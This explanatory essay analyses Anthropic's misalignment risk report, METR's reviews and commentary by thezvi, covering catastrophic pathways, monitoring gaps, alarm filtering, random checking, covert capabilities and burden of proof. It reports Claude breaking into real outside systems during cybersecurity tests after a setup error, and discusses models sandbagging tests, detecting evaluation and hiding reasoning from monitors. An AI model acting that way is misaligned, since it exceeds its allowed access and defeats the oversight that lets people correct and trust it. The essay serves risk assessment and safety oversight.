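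The report's longest argument is about misalignment. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it was unethical or illegal. This person is hypothetical and may use tools for inspecting the model that nobody has built yet. A harmful plan therefore counts as misaligned even if no overseer today could recognise it, so overseers have to estimate the likelihood of plans they cannot recognise.

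### Eight pathways and everything else

Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts: harm from unintended misalignment through one of eight listed pathways, harm from unintended misalignment through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced deliberately. Broadly, the eight pathways cover models that undermine safety research, help later models misbehave, escape their developer's control, or interfere with other AI companies and governments.

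The three parts cover every possible case. But the second is a catch-all, like "a new colour" for Schipper's urn, and Anthropic still has to guess how large that part is.

Most of Anthropic's analysis concerns the listed pathways. Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have failed to detect. For each kind, it considers the probability, the resulting harm, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. For example, if a fault has a 2 per cent chance of existing and would do $1 billion of harm, three-quarters of which safeguards would prevent, it adds $5 million to the expected harm. Anthropic mostly gives verdicts such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of figures like these.

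An undetected fault that leads to harm by a listed pathway is a known unknown, because Anthropic has considered both the fault and what a model might do with it. Pathways that nobody has thought of belong in the second part. Anthropic calls the risk from that part low because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and these eight pathways are the best it could come up with. This argument takes up about two pages, compared with nine for the argument that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without being noticed.

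The better Anthropic searched for pathways, the more reassuring the shorter argument is. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed the same eight pathways, so six months of further work added none. That would be more reassuring if a separate team had written the second list without seeing the first. Two lists from the same company are likely to have the same gaps, as Ann's and Ben's lists of software flaws did.

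The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the list of eight risk pathways useful and necessary but not sufficient. He objects that Anthropic has prepared for these eight in particular, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would cope with a ninth. In his view, the eight would be a fair sample only if the people who designed the safeguards hadn't known about them.

Anthropic has a partial defence because the pathways are broad. If a model found a new way to escape its developer's control, the escape would still fall under a listed pathway, and a safeguard that limits what an escaped model can do might still work. But their breadth also means that the missing facts can affect the first part of the calculation as well as the second. The prison governor had listed "the prisoner escapes" but underestimated its probability because of the drain.

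The scope of the calculation has also changed. The February report included harm from a model's honest mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August analysis leaves out honest mistakes, as thezvi points out, and he thinks that much of the damage in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do. Nuclear analysts also deliberately leave known dangers out of a study, but they have to account for them elsewhere. An estimate of how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe needs to include honest mistakes.

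Anthropic rates the third part, deliberate tampering, as low risk because it would be hard to do unnoticed and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended.

### Two surprises in the record

Some facts missing from earlier assessments have since come out. In February Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed automatic filters on conversations among the protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the August report disclosed that those filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its February rating to "low".

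The February verdict was too favourable because the company's own filters were off, which somebody could have discovered by checking. The danger was already on the list, and no AI system had outwitted anybody. Assessors who spend all their effort imagining exotic plans may miss ordinary facts like this one.

The second surprise was that Claude had internet access during cybersecurity tests in which it was told that it was in a simulation without any. An outside company had built the tests, and a mistake in the setup gave Claude access. In four cases it broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for outside reviewers, and that set contained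 the fourth case, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious, which makes it fairly unlikely that many similar cases remain. But the people who designed the search already knew about all four, so finding them again is weak evidence that it would detect a different kind of incident. The first scan could have discarded a transcript in which a model reached the outside world without leaving a web address or similar trace.

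### When safety depends on limited ability

By August, Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the reasoning for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

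Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

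METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, already rested partly on what those models couldn't do. In a March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models may notice when someone is testing them, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Limited ability is a good reason to call a system safe today, but ability has to be checked again for every new system. According to the February report, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would consider the danger highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, though this would depend on the models' goals and how well people monitored them.

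Anthropic's models are moving towards the second case. thezvi reports on a test in which models had to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 found the cause in 50.3 per cent of cases and Model 2 in 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. So a safety assessment that relies on a model's limited ability goes out of date about twice as quickly as it used to. METR's October review came out three months after the date Anthropic's report covered.

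It is also hard to know how close a model is to a dangerous level. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning if it comes from using AI to do the research, and in August it thought that its models hadn't reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and concluded that the models plausibly had reached it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic and METR disagreed about a danger that both had identified and were trying to measure, but nobody can set a warning level for an ability they haven't thought of.

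A large failure may come without smaller ones before it. Anthropic acknowledges that models' abilities and behaviour could change suddenly as they get larger, and thezvi gives a reason to expect this. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught won't try a plan with a 10 per cent chance of success. It may gain an ability long before using it is worth the risk, so overseers might see no failed attempts before then. Schipper's patient agent, who works honestly for nine rounds, also gives the principal no warning.

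### What tests and monitors look for

Most safety tests check for dangers that somebody has already described. A 2026 audit sorted AI safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, into four categories by how well people understood the risks. It put 170 under known risks and only two under risks that nobody had foreseen.

This is partly unavoidable. Whoever writes a benchmark has to decide what counts as failing it, which is hard to do for a danger they haven't imagined. The alternative is a more open-ended search, in which testers spend weeks with a model, note whatever surprises them and then ask what harm it could lead to. This is slower than running a benchmark, and the results are hard to compare between models.

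In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, the documents that set out how each company will manage severe risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and most of the frameworks included no systematic process for identifying unknown risks. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company may do more in practice than its framework describes.

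The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is also concerned that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps so that people will release it or watch it less closely. Anthropic's methods for measuring whether models notice they are being tested are imperfect, so models may notice more often than Anthropic believes.

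Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem. Anthropic uses AI models to check a large share of its staff's exchanges with Claude for deception of the user, sabotage, attempts to weaken security or hide activity, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. thezvi would add a category for anything the monitor doesn't understand, and would give every output some small chance of being checked, however harmless it seemed.

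If overseers checked outputs at random, a model could not be sure that any particular output would go unseen. If they checked 1 per cent of outputs, a plan that took 300 steps would have a 95 per cent chance of having at least one step checked. But the checker would still have to recognise a problem from that step. Someone who does not know how air conditioners work may not recognise a cooling machine from a complete drawing of one, and a single line of the drawing would tell them even less.

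A category for puzzling behaviour would also create a lot of work. Suppose a company's models produce a million outputs a week and the monitor flags one in 1,000 as puzzling. That makes 1,000 cases a week, while Anthropic's researchers review about 50 by hand. Anthropic already filters its alarms to keep the workload manageable. The filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the real ones.

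Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it did serious harm, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching each attempt, they have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one in ten. The second figure assumes that missing one attempt does not make monitors more likely to miss the others. If monitors miss an attempt because they lack a fact needed to recognise it, they will probably miss the other nine for the same reason.

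A METR staff member who attacked the monitoring system as a test found several new weaknesses. It is reassuring that none were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, but because the test found several new ones, there are probably others still undiscovered.

### Ability, means and aims

Arguments that an AI system is safe mostly rely on one of three claims: that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, that it has too few means of doing so, or that it doesn't aim at harm. Unknown facts affect each of these claims differently.

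A developer might argue that a model can't carry out any long and difficult project. This argument covers all such plans, including those nobody has imagined. The developer needs a complete list of the abilities that would be enough for serious harm, rather than a list of plans. For example, an assessor who tested only general skill at Go would have rated the program that beat KataGo as harmless.

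The developer also needs to know every way of bringing out the model's abilities. A model that fails a task by itself may succeed with a better tool, a hint or a second model to check its work, so testers who haven't thought of the right combination will underestimate it.

An argument from limited means depends less on what the agent knows, but it requires the developer to have a complete list of the connections between the agent and everything else. Anthropic's evaluators believed that their simulation had no internet access, but in many runs it did. Layzell's oscillators had a less obvious connection, to a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

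An agent's connections are easier to check than its thoughts. Anthropic's partner could have found the mistake by running a simple program that tried to open a web page. The larger difficulty is that people want to use AI agents for work that requires money, computers and contact with other people. A company that gives an agent these things has to rely on one of the other two arguments instead.

An AI system with good aims would protect people even from dangers that no human ever learns about. No other argument for safety covers such dangers. A householder with an honest and careful engineer doesn't need to know that some refrigerants are poisonous, because the engineer will avoid them or mention the danger. But an engineer who doesn't know that a gas is poisonous could still use it by mistake.

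A developer can rely on a model's aims only if it knows they will hold in every situation the model may meet. Nobody can list all those situations, let alone test them. Anthropic recognises this and treats misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances as a separate case, which it is less confident of having ruled out. Those circumstances could be rare, or impossible to reproduce in tests, as when a model is sure that nobody is testing it.

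The strength of test evidence about a model's aims also depends on how well the model can hide them. Suppose assessors think, before testing, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the tests would expose a misaligned model 95 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent. If the model is good at hiding and the tests would expose it only 20 per cent of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

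Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. It reports that models are poor at complicated reasoning unless they write it out, and poor at keeping things out of the text they write while thinking. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise.

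Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too. So, in Ord and colleagues' terms, its separate reasons for confidence are less independent than they look. A reliable way to elicit what a model knows would help a great deal, since it would work even if the model were good at hiding things.

### Who has to prove what

Sceptics object that no test result could count against an appeal to unknown abilities. If testers find a dangerous ability, the system is judged dangerous, and if they find nothing, it may be hiding the ability or they may have looked in the wrong place. In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared claims of this kind to the claim that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun. He argued that being unable to disprove such a claim is no reason to believe it.

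The sceptics add that a gap in a safety report doesn't mean the system is dangerous. METR's position supports them. Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, but their best guess was still that the risk was low. Quoting only the first finding as proof of danger would misuse it.

A missing argument can be weak evidence if one would expect to see it. thezvi expected better arguments from Anthropic and assumed the company had published its best ones. After reading them, he became modestly less confident that the risk was low. This is reasonable, though it depends on how good one expected the arguments to be.

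The main reply to the sceptics is that whoever claims a system is safe should have to support the claim. Unlike the claim that Russell's teapot does not exist, a safety claim is one that people rely on. A company that releases an AI system exposes other people to the consequences if its assessment is wrong, and it usually knows much more about the system than they do.

The United States adopted this rule for medicines after a disaster in 1937. An American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Even a critic who had never heard of diethylene glycol could have pointed out that nobody had tested whether the medicine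 was poisonous.

If a developer had to prove that a system had no unknown abilities, no system could pass, and the rule would amount to a ban. Drug companies don't have to meet such a standard. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar patients will have it. Regulators can then decide whether that risk is acceptable given the drug's benefits. Testing an AI system 3,000 times gives a weaker assurance, because the system may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently.

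The burden is easier to apply fairly when both sides say beforehand what would change their minds. Anthropic says it should be possible to limit the danger from one of the pathways, and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. thezvi asks it to say when that would be and what it would then do. The same demand applies to people who warn of unknown abilities. They could agree, for example, to lower their estimate if several outside teams with full access to a system spent six months looking for a way around its safeguards and found none.
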